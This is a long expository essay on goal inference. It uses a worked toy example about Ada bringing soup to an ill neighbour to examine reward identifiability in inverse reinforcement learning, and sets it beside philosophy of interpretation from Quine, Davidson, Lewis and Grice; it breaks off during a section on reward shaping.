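# Interpreting what people say and inferring what they want: can the two be separated?

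## A worked case: one set of words and deeds, two goals

Goal inference means trying to work out what a person wants from what they say and do. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing, and several disciplines study it formally. Philosophers of language ask how a hearer gets from a sentence to what the speaker meant by it, psychologists model how people infer motives from behaviour, and economists and computer scientists estimate preferences from long series of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the economists' and computer scientists' methods in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that both groups face the same identification problem: many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour.

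Nobody can see a want directly, so an interpreter has to infer it from what a person does and says. This requires assumptions about how wants lead to deeds and why people say things. The conclusion depends partly on the evidence and partly on those assumptions. If it depends too much on the assumptions, the interpreter can't settle what a person's words mean first and ask what the person wants afterwards. An invented case with a single choice is enough to show the difficulty, and is small enough to work through by hand.

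### Ada and her neighbour

Ada's neighbour is sometimes ill. On evenings when the neighbour is ill, Ada can bring soup or stay at home. She always brings soup, and at the door she always says "I want you to be well". On evenings when the neighbour is well, Ada has nothing to decide. Soup lowers an ill neighbour's chance of being ill the next day from 0.5 to 0.1. A neighbour who is well has a 0.2 chance of being ill the next day.

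The *record* is everything an interpreter has observed Ada do and say. Her *policy* is the rule for what she would do or say in every situation, observed or not. In this example, her whole policy is to bring soup and say the sentence if the neighbour is ill. A *reward function* gives each pair of situation and act a number for how much the person wants it. A *goal model* is a hypothesis about someone's reward function, and here are two for Ada.

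| On a day when... | Benevolent model | Whimsical model |
|---|---|---|
| the neighbour is well | 1 | 0 |
| the neighbour is ill and Ada brings soup and says the sentence | 0 | 1 |
| the neighbour is ill and Ada stays at home | 0 | 0 |

The benevolent Ada wants her neighbour to be well. The whimsical Ada wants to carry out a pattern (illness, soup, sentence) for its own sake. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value a reward tomorrow at 0.9 of the same reward today, and a reward the day after at 0.81.

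Philosophers' standard terms for this contrast are instrumental and ultimate desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* defines instrumental desires as those people have because they think satisfying them will lead to something else they desire, and ultimate desires as those whose objects they want for their own sake. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street forms an instrumental desire to go there. Soup is an instrumental desire for the benevolent Ada and an ultimate one for the whimsical Ada. In this old dispute, benevolence is usually contrasted with self-interest, which Hobbes thought lay behind every gift. The whimsical Ada's ultimate desire is neither benevolent nor selfish in that way, since she gets nothing from the visits beyond making them. Another example is the desire that great works of art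 survive.

### Why both goals lead to soup

If the goal is benevolence, an evening when the neighbour is well is worth more than one when the neighbour is ill by an amount G, which includes the value of later days, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per day. A well evening is worth 1 now and leaves a 0.8 chance that the neighbour is well tomorrow. An ill evening with soup is worth 0 now and leaves a 0.9 chance. So G = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.9) × G, which gives G = 1/1.09, or about 0.92. Soup raises an ill neighbour's chance of being well tomorrow from 0.5 to 0.9, so bringing it is better than staying at home by 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.92, or about 0.33.

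Under the whimsical model, the same arithmetic makes an evening when the neighbour is ill worth 0.92 more to Ada than one when the neighbour is well. If she weighs the consequences, she has some reason to stay at home, because a neighbour who gets no soup is more likely to be ill tomorrow and need another visit. That prospect is worth 0.33 to her, but she would have to give up tonight's visit, which is worth 1. Taking soup is therefore still better, by about 0.67.

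Under the general test that Rawat and Rust set out, known as Bellman's equation, a policy is optimal if, in every situation, the act it prescribes does at least as well as any other, counting what follows. Ada has a choice in only one situation, and soup passes the test under both models. This result doesn't depend on careful tuning. Soup is the better choice under the benevolent model as long as it lowers the risk of illness at all, and it would be the better choice under the whimsical model even if a night without soup made illness the next day certain.

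The two models imply the same conduct, which is odd because they have little else in common. On every day that Ada actually lives through, one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.

### Why more evenings do not help

*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for revising the odds between two hypotheses given new evidence. It multiplies the prior odds of the first hypothesis against the second by the probability of the evidence under the first, divided by its probability under the second. Psychologists use the rule to model how people infer what someone wants. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, describe the approach as Bayesian inference in a model of rational action.

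For Ada the ratio is 1 every evening, because both models predict soup with certainty and the neighbour's recoveries and relapses depend on the soup, not on the motive behind it. An interpreter who thinks benevolence nine times as likely as whimsy before the first visit will still think so after the thousandth. Most people would start with much longer odds against whimsy, since the whimsical goal is bizarre, but those odds come from experience of other people, not from anything Ada did.

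The calculation also relied on two assumptions the interpreter made without observing them, one about acts and one about words. The assumption about acts is the *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, with whatever errors and biases the person is prone to. The planner above makes no errors. The assumption about words is the *reading rule*. The interpreter took Ada to be speaking sincerely under the benevolent model and reciting a line that belongs to the pattern under the whimsical model. The planner and reading rule together make up the *interpretive rule*.

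If either part changes, the odds may change too. Suppose the interpreter insists that Ada speaks sincerely whatever her goal. This reading rule settles which goal she has, because a whimsical Ada would never say "I want you to be well", and hearing Ada say it on one evening would rule that goal out.

A different planner can have the opposite effect. Many researchers assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and so choose better options more often. With the values worked out above, a noisily rational Ada would bring soup on about 58% of ill evenings if benevolent and 66% if whimsical. Soup on ten ill evenings in a row would then multiply the odds that she is whimsical by about 3.6. This apparent evidence depends on the arbitrary choice to score a well day and a soup visit at 1 each. If a well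 day is scored at about 2 instead, the two models again predict the same visits. The problem is far worse with no restriction on the planner, because any goal then fits any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* computes a reward function from observed behaviour, while ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the inverse problem as inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions may lead to the same optimal policy. A reward function is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), a common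 response to leftover ambiguity has been to add constraints or assumptions until only one reward function remains. The result is then unique partly because of the researcher's choices.

The method is still useful. Rawat and Rust's main example is a Google Maps system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A route planner mostly has to suggest the kinds of routes drivers already choose, on roads much like the ones they already use, so two reward functions that predict the same driving are equally good for this purpose.

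### What a helper should do

The difference starts to matter when somebody acting on Ada's behalf changes her situation. Suppose a helper can offer the neighbour a vaccine that ends the illness for good.

Under Ada's current policy, the neighbour is ill on a steady fraction *f* of evenings, where *f* = 0.1*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*). Solving this gives *f* = 2/11, so Ada visits on about 18% of evenings and the neighbour is well on the other 82%. The benevolent score averages 0.82 a day and the whimsical score 0.18. With the vaccine, the neighbour is always well and Ada never visits again, so the benevolent score rises to 1 and the whimsical score falls to 0.

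The gain under one model equals the loss under the other. A helper who cares only about Ada's wants, and who counts a well day and a visit as equally important, should therefore offer the vaccine if benevolence is more likely than not and withhold it otherwise. The decision depends entirely on those odds, which the record doesn't change. Any decent helper would also give weight to the neighbour's own interest in the vaccine, but the case leaves it out to isolate the question of what Ada wants. A more powerful helper could do worse than withhold a vaccine. Keeping the neighbour permanently ill would raise Ada's score from 0.18 to 1 if she is whimsical, but lower it from 0.82 to 0 if she is benevolent.

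Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a more everyday example. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues argue that common methods of learning from choices tend to confuse these two motives, because they assume that people compare options by the rewards the options contain, when people also consider what comes later.

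Marklund and colleagues then prove how much harm the confusion can do in a small artificial world. An agent there spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. A terminal goal gives a large reward, but to reach it the agent has to pass through an intermediate state with a reward of -1, and afterwards it returns to the common state for a long time. Suppose a program's reward function gives the intermediate state a little credit for leading to the goal. If the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave, the program stays in the intermediate state and loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible average in this world. The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be much wider and leave the general result to future work.

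### Agreeing on the record and agreeing on the policy

Watching for longer or in better places might help the interpreter tell which goal the person has. That depends on where the two goals would lead the person to say or do different things.

On a third goal model, Ada wants the other residents to think her kind. If somebody has been on the landing at every visit so far, this model fits the record as well as benevolence does. The two models predict different conduct on an ill evening with nobody about, so one such evening would separate them. *Action understanding with presentational goals*, by Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg, reports an experiment built on this contrast. In it, 100 people saw picture stories in which a character called Red picks a piece of fruit before Green does, once alone with Green and once with a third character watching. In one story, Red takes the apple they both prefer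 when no one is watching, but leaves it for Green when the third character is there. From pairs of scenes like these, participants drew systematic conclusions about how Red felt about Green and what Red wanted the onlooker to think. Research on altruism uses the same method. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, social psychologists vary the circumstances so that helping is sometimes the best way to relieve the other person's need and sometimes the best way for the helper to gain some benefit.

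Ada's benevolent and whimsical goals are harder to tell apart because both lead to the same full policy. Her world contains only one choice, and the interpreter has already seen how she makes it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a learner who sees only stretches of an agent's behaviour from one who is given the agent's full policy. Even the second learner could not tell which of the two goals Ada has. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point for noisily rational agents that, within one fixed environment, a learner cannot detect some differences between reward functions however many demonstrations it collects.

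But a policy covers only the situations someone has listed. If the list included a vaccine that Ada could accept or refuse for her neighbour, the two policies would diverge. Amin and Singh call reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* only if they lead to the same conduct in every possible environment, such as one that gives 1 for each well day and one that gives 2. They regard that difference as a matter of units, like dollars and cents. Benevolence and whimsy are not equivalent in this sense, even though they lead to the same conduct on Ada's street as it is now.

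This also answers a sceptic who says that two goals with the same policy are really one goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) presents the most widely held theory of desire, on which to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Only the benevolent Ada is disposed to fetch a vaccine if she hears of one, so the two Adas already differ, even if no vaccine ever turns up. On rival theories, which tie desire to pleasure, they also differ on the quiet evenings, when only one of them is glad.

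Real people are in Ada's position most of the time. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an interpreter always has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx hopes to do this by inferring some values from others, because he thinks human values have a rational structure. An interpreter could ask Ada about vaccines, but her answer would be more words, which also need a reading rule.

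### Three things that "interpreting a statement" can mean

So far, Ada's statement "I want you to be well" has counted as part of her behaviour, just like carrying the soup. Interpreting the statement could mean any of three things.

An interpreter may want to know what the sentence means in English. It means that the speaker wants the person addressed to be in good health. Anyone who knows English and can see who is talking to whom can work this out, and the answer is the same for both Adas.

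The interpreter may instead want to know what Ada means by it. The distinction between sentence meaning and speaker meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) discusses his example of one person who says he is low on gas and another who replies that there is a station around the corner. The second speaker conveys that the station is open, as far as he knows, although the sentence does not entail it. Grice analysed speaker meaning in terms of intentions. A driver who flashes her lights at an oncoming car at night means that the other car's lights are off if she intends its driver to believe so, intends him to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of his reason for believing it.

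On this analysis, the whimsical Ada could be either of two people. One is lying, because she intends her neighbour to believe that she cares, and to believe it partly because he sees that she intends him to. She means exactly what the benevolent Ada means, but it is false. The other is reciting, as an actor does, and has no such intention. She doesn't mean that she cares, even though she says the same English sentence.

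Finally, the interpreter may be trying to find out what Ada wants. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* distinguishes this from the other questions with the example "I love turnips". The speaker says that she loves turnips, is probably asserting it, and perhaps wants her audience to try some. No one would confuse loving turnips with wanting a guest to try them. The confusion is easier in Ada's case because her sentence is itself about what she wants. If she is sincere, the sentence's meaning in English, what she means by it and what she wants all match, and it is easy to forget that her sincerity was an assumption.

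On Grice's analysis, the boundaries are less clear than this list suggests. If meaning something is intending to produce a belief in a hearer, then finding out what Ada means already requires judging one of her aims, though a small and local one. Her neighbour could be right that she intends him to think she cares and still not know whether she does.

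## Philosophers on fixing meaning, belief and desire together

In Ada's case, the interpreter assumed that she speaks English and knows soup helps. If she thought soup made her neighbour worse, the same visits would look like spite. The interpreter could listen to what she says about soup, but if she spoke an unknown language, the interpreter would first have to learn what her sentences meant. To do that, the interpreter would have to notice which sentences she accepts in which situations, and this depends on what she believes about those situations.

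An interpreter has to work out what Ada means, believes and wants from only two kinds of evidence, the sentences she assents to and the choices she makes. Whether she assents to a sentence depends on what it means and what she believes, and her choices depend on what she believes and what she wants. An interpreter who gets a belief wrong can therefore still fit all the evidence by making compensating errors about a meaning and a desire. For this reason, several philosophers have argued that an interpreter has to assign meaning, belief and desire together.

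### Quine's field linguist

The argument grew out of a thought experiment by the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* retells. A translator in the Amazon meets a man whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". Once she has worked out which of his words mean yes and no, she tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations. He says yes when another rabbit appears and no when an owl does.

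A second translator suspects that the man's people don't believe in whole objects, so he guesses "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". This guess passes the same tests, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. The strange belief and translation together fit the man's answers as well as an ordinary belief and translation do.

Quine concluded that there is no fact, known or unknown, about which translation is right. He held that physical facts settle whatever facts there are, and that the ones relevant to meaning are a speaker's dispositions to say yes or no in observable circumstances. If several translations fit all those dispositions, nothing else could make one of them correct. The argument depends mostly on the claim about dispositions. Someone who thinks that meaning also depends on what goes on inside a speaker's head can accept everything Quine says about the rabbit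 and still reject his conclusion.

Quine hardly mentions desire in his story, but the translators rely on an assumption about what the man wants. His yes is evidence about rabbits only if he wants to answer truthfully, and he might prefer to please his visitors or get rid of them.

### Davidson's charity and Davidson's choices

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, used *radical interpretation* to mean working out a speaker's language and beliefs from scratch. The interpreter starts out knowing which sentences the speaker holds true, but not what they mean. The speaker holds each one true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes, so the interpreter provisionally assumes that her beliefs are mostly correct. If she accepts a sentence when it rains and rejects it when it doesn't, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

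This assumption is the *principle of charity*. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) quotes a passage in which Davidson looks for a theory that makes the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", judged by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson thought of charity as a condition of understanding anyone, not as a kindness. If there were no limit on how strange a speaker's beliefs could be, any sentence could mean anything.

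In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn denies that interpretation has to be charitable. He argues that if it did, sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would never arise, which he thinks absurd. He would have the interpreter attribute perceptual states first, then beliefs and meanings. The interpreter then doesn't have to assume that the speaker is mostly right, but still has to assume something about how people get from what they perceive to what they believe.

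Charity by itself doesn't tell the interpreter what the speaker wants. Davidson later brought in desire through decision theory, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) describe his method in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. Decision theorists treat a rational person as maximising *expected utility*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the person thinks it is. According to a *representation theorem*, if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities that would produce exactly those preferences. Davidson took such a theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory and replaced its propositions with sentences of the speaker's language.

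His interpreter observes which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, without understanding either. The interpreter uses the pattern of her choices to identify the expression that means "not both X and Y", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". Once the interpreter knows how sentences combine, he can use the theorem to assign each one a degree of belief and a degree of desire. He treats the strongly believed sentences as those the speaker holds true, and uses the principle of charity to work out what they mean.

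This is an ingenious way into the circle, since it starts from choices and interprets words last. But picking a sentence is an act that needs interpreting like any other. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention, then set aside, the puzzle of how an observer can tell that the speaker wants the sentence she picks to be true and doesn't simply believe that it is.

### Lewis's six constraints

David Lewis made the problem as general as he could. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how Karl would move and what sounds he would make in other circumstances, and who has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis wasn't offering a practical method. His question was "how do the facts determine these facts?" He answered with six constraints, which he took from common-sense ideas about people:

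- Charity: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, in our opinion, with allowances for the life he has led.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Of the things he could do, he does the one with the highest expected utility.
- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to share a convention of speaking truthfully in their language, and expect it of each other.
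- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all Karl's sentences.
- Manifestation: what Karl is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy.
- Triangle: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Rationalization is an error-free planner, and Manifestation is a reading rule. The exception in Manifestation matters for separating words from goals because Karl's words show his beliefs only if he has no reason to deceive, and whether he has one depends on what he wants.

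In Lewis's reconstruction of Davidson's approach, the interpreter guesses the beliefs of a speaker, Karl, by charity, sets aside occasions when he seems to have a reason to lie, works out his language, and only then infers his desires from his conduct. Lewis noted that if those desires give Karl new reasons to lie, the interpreter has to start again. He also thought the approach relied too heavily on speech, because what Karl does without speaking is evidence of his beliefs too.

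Lewis preferred the opposite order. His interpreter first works out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does, treating speech as more behaviour to explain, and then assigns meanings to his words. That would separate inferring what Karl wants from interpreting what he says. Lewis hoped that nothing would be lost by working in this order, but he didn't prove it. If it failed, the interpreter would have to work out beliefs, desires and meanings together, which he said "would be no great defeat". That is true for his imaginary interpreter, who can try every possible combination, but it would be a serious problem for a real interpreter, who can't.

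### Two kinds of charity, two Karls

The principle of charity has several versions, which can lead to different conclusions about what a person wants. Suppose the elders in Karl's village have always taught that certain berries cure fever, when the berries actually make it worse. Karl feeds some to a feverish neighbour and says "Nok", a word nobody has translated.

| | Charity that maximises truth | Charity that allows for Karl's upbringing |
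|---|---|---|
| "Nok" means | this makes a fever worse | this cures a fever |
| Karl believes that the berries | make a fever worse | cure a fever |
| Karl wants his neighbour | to stay ill | to get well |

On Davidson's version, the interpreter assigns meanings that make as many as possible of the sentences Karl believes come out true. Considered alone, "Nok" is true if it means that the berries make a fever worse. But then Karl knows what the berries do, and feeding them to his neighbour makes sense only if he wants the man to stay ill. Lewis proposed an improved version, on which the interpreter assumes that Karl shares our basic values and forms beliefs from his evidence roughly as we would have done. Karl is then a kind man who was wrongly taught that the berries help.

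The two versions give Karl different beliefs, and as a result only one makes him a poisoner. More evidence might help. If Karl also took the berries when he had a fever himself, the version that makes him a poisoner would have to say that he wanted his own illness too. Davidson applied charity to a whole language at once, so he could accept that one of Karl's sentences was false if that made Karl more sensible. Lewis considered a cruder version, which gives Karl as many of our own beliefs and desires as possible. It would produce a tie, because the poisoner shares our belief about the berries and the kind man shares our desire.

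Charitable interpretation also depends on who is interpreting. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three interpreters with different beliefs and desires would each arrive at a different charitable interpretation of the same person. Lewis anticipated the objection that charity is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair reply to someone who wants an interpreter with no opinions, but it doesn't help when two interpreters disagree.

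Charity does settle Ada's case in favour of benevolence. Lewis later wrote that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible" (quoted in Elliott 2023, *Radical Misinterpretation*). Wanting to complete a pattern of illness, soup and sentence for its own sake is not much more intelligible. But this verdict comes from a general view of what people are like, as did the low starting probability of whimsy.

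### The trilemma

If a representation theorem could recover beliefs and desires from choices alone, an interpreter would need much less charity. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examined the existing theorems and found that each fails in at least one of three ways: it leaves the answer underdetermined, it doesn't apply to ordinary people, or it needs information the interpreter can't have.

The problem with Jeffrey's theory, which Davidson and Lewis both had in mind, is underdetermination. In it, preferences fix only the product of probability and utility, so an interpreter can often assume a weaker belief and a stronger desire and predict the same choices. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine a woman called Karla who compares two prospects. She has a successful career in both, but in one it snows in London in December and in the other it snows in Copenhagen. She may well think the Copenhagen prospect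 is more likely, but even someone who knew all her preferences couldn't rule out that she thinks the London one is.

The problem affects the interpretation of her language as well as her beliefs. Suppose one set of probabilities that fits Karla's preferences gives 0.6 to one sentence and 0.4 to another, while a second set that fits just as well reverses the numbers. If she holds a sentence true when she thinks it more than 50% likely, the choice of set determines which sentence she counts as holding true. An interpreter who then applies Davidson's principle of charity will translate her language differently depending on which set they started with.

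Other theories avoid this by requiring more of people's preferences, but then they no longer apply to ordinary people. Leonard Savage's theory of 1954 gives unique probabilities, but only for someone with preferences about a vast range of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that would bring it about no matter what happens. Later theorists reduced the requirement to two such acts. Even so, Karla would need an attitude to an impossible act, one with the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. If having beliefs and desires required preferences like these, nobody would have beliefs or desires. Jeffrey's theory also gives a unique ranking of beliefs if, for everything a person considers, there is something they would like better, without limit. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people are like that.

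The remaining theories need information that the interpreter can't get. James Joyce, a philosopher of decision theory, adds facts about which of two things a person thinks more likely, but those are among the facts the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An experimenter can offer chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice of meals reveals a preference between the two conditionals. Davidson's interpreter could offer the sentences themselves, but his method can identify only connectives like "and", where the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts, and Bradley's "if" isn't one of these.

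Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the difficulty is built into the project, because constraints weak enough for everyone to meet allow too many interpretations. They don't claim to have shown that no future theory could succeed.

### Elliott's defence of Lewis

Elliott replies that Lewis never needed a representation theorem. On Elliott's reading, these theorems show that preferences do not generally fix beliefs and desires, even for a perfectly rational person. He also points out that a person's preferences can agree with Jeffrey's theory without meeting every condition of the theorem about it. And Lewis thought people are only roughly rational, so he didn't need them to meet ideal standards.

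Elliott is even more doubtful than his opponents about reading preferences from choices. Karl is cycling along a path and sees another cyclist coming towards him in the wrong lane. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. To find out whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, an experimenter might remove the option of changing lanes. But if Karl learns that he can't change lanes, he may suppose that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. Removing the option has changed his beliefs, so his choice doesn't reveal the preference he had before.

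On Elliott's account, Lewis relied on the causal roles of Karl's inner states. A desire for coffee, for example, is a state that typically combines with beliefs about where coffee is to cause him to go there. These roles also include what Karl would do if he saw things he never actually sees. In Elliott's example, part of what makes Karl afraid of clowns is that he would run from a red nose, even if he never sees one. When several sets of beliefs and desires fit the causal roles equally well, Lewis chose between them using further principles about which are reasonable for a human being.

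The roles needn't be the ones the states play in Karl himself. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, called his earlier statement of the problem "unduly individualistic" and compared Karl to a pocket calculator. In a certain model, a particular hardware state stores a number in register 17. Lewis thought that a defective calculator of that model in the same state can still have the number in the register, even if the state does nothing useful there. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that makes other people pursue fame, even if nothing he does suggests it.

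So the two sides agree that choices alone don't settle what an ordinary person believes and wants. They disagree about what else an interpreter may use, and in what order. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think preferences are the only plausible starting point for an interpreter who doesn't yet know any facts about the person's mind. To apply charity, for example, the interpreter must know what Karla's evidence is and what she believed before she received it, and these are already facts about her mind. Elliott sees no need for a starting point, and defines experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions together, through one network of causes that runs from the senses to behaviour. The two sides also disagree about whether Lewis must guarantee a single answer. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think he must, because they believe there is one correct answer and the physical facts must fix it.

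Elliott has the stronger argument about Lewis, but his defence doesn't cover Davidson, whose method does depend on a representation theorem. It also doesn't show that Lewis's constraints pick out one interpretation. Elliott himself says that Lewis only sketched the principles, and he quotes Lewis's admission that matching the causal roles would "underdetermine the assignment of content very badly" without further help. The defence also relies on evidence about inner states, other people and situations that never arise, so it doesn't help an interpreter who has only a record of what Karl said and did.

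### Grice on intention, and the case for convention

Davidson and Lewis connected words to goals through belief, but Paul Grice connected them directly. On his analysis, to mean something is to intend a hearer to believe it, partly because the hearer recognises that intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives the cases that led Grice to require this recognition. In one, Jones leaves Smith's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect Smith. Jones intends to produce a belief, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, because he needs his intention to stay hidden. In the other, Andy shows Bob a photograph of Bob's wife being too familiar with another man. Andy's intention is open, but the photograph would convince Bob whatever Andy intended, so Grice didn't count this as meaning something either.

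Grice also thought that a sentence has its meaning because of what people standardly intend when they use it. A person can mean something without using a sentence at all. Someone who answers "How are you feeling?" by taking a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag means that she is unwell.

The opposing view is that public rules fix what words mean, whatever the speaker is trying to do. A poker player who says "check" when it is his turn has checked, even if he intended to bet. A station employee who announces the four o'clock train to London may not care whether anyone believes it, but still communicates the departure time. The philosopher Robert Brandom bases a theory of meaning on shared norms of this kind. On his theory, the meaning of "New York is east of Pittsburgh" consists in its links to other sentences, such as "Pittsburgh is west of New York", and the rules of the practice set those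 links. Grice's followers reply that the announcer's words mean what they do because of what people usually intend by them, and that acts like checking belong to the study of institutions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the point about institutions weak, since a player who checks surely communicates that she is checking.

The two views are closer than they look, because Lewis explained a language as a convention and explained the convention in terms of beliefs and desires. His example is a word, "Ionlay!", that speakers use when a lion is present. Among other things, a speaker named Karl wants to say it only when there is a lion, believes that the others want the same, and expects a lion when he hears it. The word's meaning still depends on goals, but the whole community shares them. An interpreter can therefore learn what Ada's sentence means from other English speakers, without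 knowing her own goals or whether she is sincere.

Children may offer some evidence for this kind of separation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday, but they don't pass the usual tests of understanding that other people can have false beliefs until they are about three and a half or four. Some researchers find earlier signs of this ability. The tests are also only about beliefs, and a one-year-old who can't yet track a false belief may still have a good idea of what somebody wants.

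### A gap in knowledge, a missing constraint, or no fact

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are realists about the mind. They assume that even when two interpretations fit everything an interpreter knows, there is a fact about which is right. If Karla thinks snow is more likely in Copenhagen, then it is false to interpret her as thinking the opposite, even if no choice she could make would reveal the mistake.

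Davidson was less worried, and compared different acceptable interpretations to Fahrenheit and Centigrade, which record the same facts in different numbers. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that critics doubt whether the differences his theory allows are so harmless. The comparison certainly fails for Ada. Switching temperature scales never changes whether a room is getting warmer, but the benevolent and whimsical Adas disagree about whether to accept a vaccine.

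That difference also limits Quine's scepticism. He judged whether there was a fact about meaning by the speaker's dispositions, and the two Adas have different dispositions. By that standard there is a fact about which Ada she is, even if an interpreter can't tell. Karla's two sets of probabilities are harder, because they yield the same preferences in every case that Jeffrey's theory covers. A follower of Quine could well say that there is no fact about which set is hers.

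Lewis took a position between these. He accepted that some people's attitudes are unclear in themselves, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. By 1983, he also accepted that if several schemes of interpretation tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those schemes conflict. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, Lewis wrote, they would only have proved that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

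No proof could refute this, because Lewis would take any proof as a reason to keep looking for the missing constraint. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it is foolhardy to go on hoping that decision theorists will find it. Even if Lewis is right, an interpreter who has to act before anyone finds it, and who settles on one goal anyway, is relying on an assumption of their own.

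## Proofs about rational people: which goals the same choices allow

Lewis's interpreter had to work out what Karl believed, meant and wanted all at once. Mathematicians have studied a much easier version of the task, in which the person makes no mistakes and knows how the world works. The interpreter also knows how the world works, along with the person's discount factor and whole policy, and has to infer only the reward function. Even then, more than one reward function always fits the policy, but several theorems describe exactly which ones do.

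### Constants and units

Amin and Singh point out that no experiment can rule out a reward function that gives everything the same number. Someone with that reward function wouldn't care what happened, so any conduct would be optimal for her. Amin and Singh also explain why we shouldn't expect a learning program to always recognise indifference. An indifferent person may behave just like someone with a goal, so a program that never missed indifference would wrongly classify the person with the goal as indifferent.

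Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change a person's choices, because it changes only the units, like converting dollars to cents. Adding the same number to every reward usually doesn't change them either. If four situations are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to someone, she makes the same choices as a person for whom they are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the number of rewards is fixed or otherwise under control. Suppose a traveller gets a reward of −1 for each minute of a journey and nothing after he arrives. Adding 2 to each minute's reward makes it 1, so he would do best never to arrive. The review also points out that a noisily rational person's rewards and noise can grow together without changing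 any choice, so a researcher has to fix the noise level before working out the size of the rewards.

Units also matter when a helper weighs one person's wants against another's. If Ada wanted to keep visiting and her neighbour wanted the vaccine, their separate choices wouldn't show whose want was stronger.

### Shaping: paying for a result in advance

A less obvious change moves rewards from one day to another. Take any function Φ that gives each situation a number, and replace the reward function r with

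r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s is today's situation, a is the act, s′ is tomorrow's situation, γ is the discount factor, and E averages over the situations that might follow. Researchers call this change *shaping*. Every day, the new function deducts Φ for the situation the person is in and adds the discounted Φ for the one she moves to. Tomorrow's deduction, discounted to today, cancels today's addition, and the same happens on every later day. The total therefore changes only by −Φ for the situation she started in. She can't change where she started, so shaping doesn't affect which policy is best.

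Ada's case gives a small example. Under the benevolent model, we can score a well day at 2.03 instead of 1, which changes only the units. We can then let Φ be the total that a benevolent Ada could expect if she never brought soup, which is 15.28 on an evening when the neighbour is well and 12.5 when he is ill.

| | Benevolent reward | Deduct Φ today | Add 0.9 × expected Φ tomorrow | Shaped reward |
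|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour well | 2.03 | −15.28 | +13.25 | 0 |
| Neighbour ill, Ada brings soup | 0 | −12.5 | +13.5 | 1 |
| Neighbour ill, Ada stays at home | 0 | −12.5 | +12.5 | 0 |

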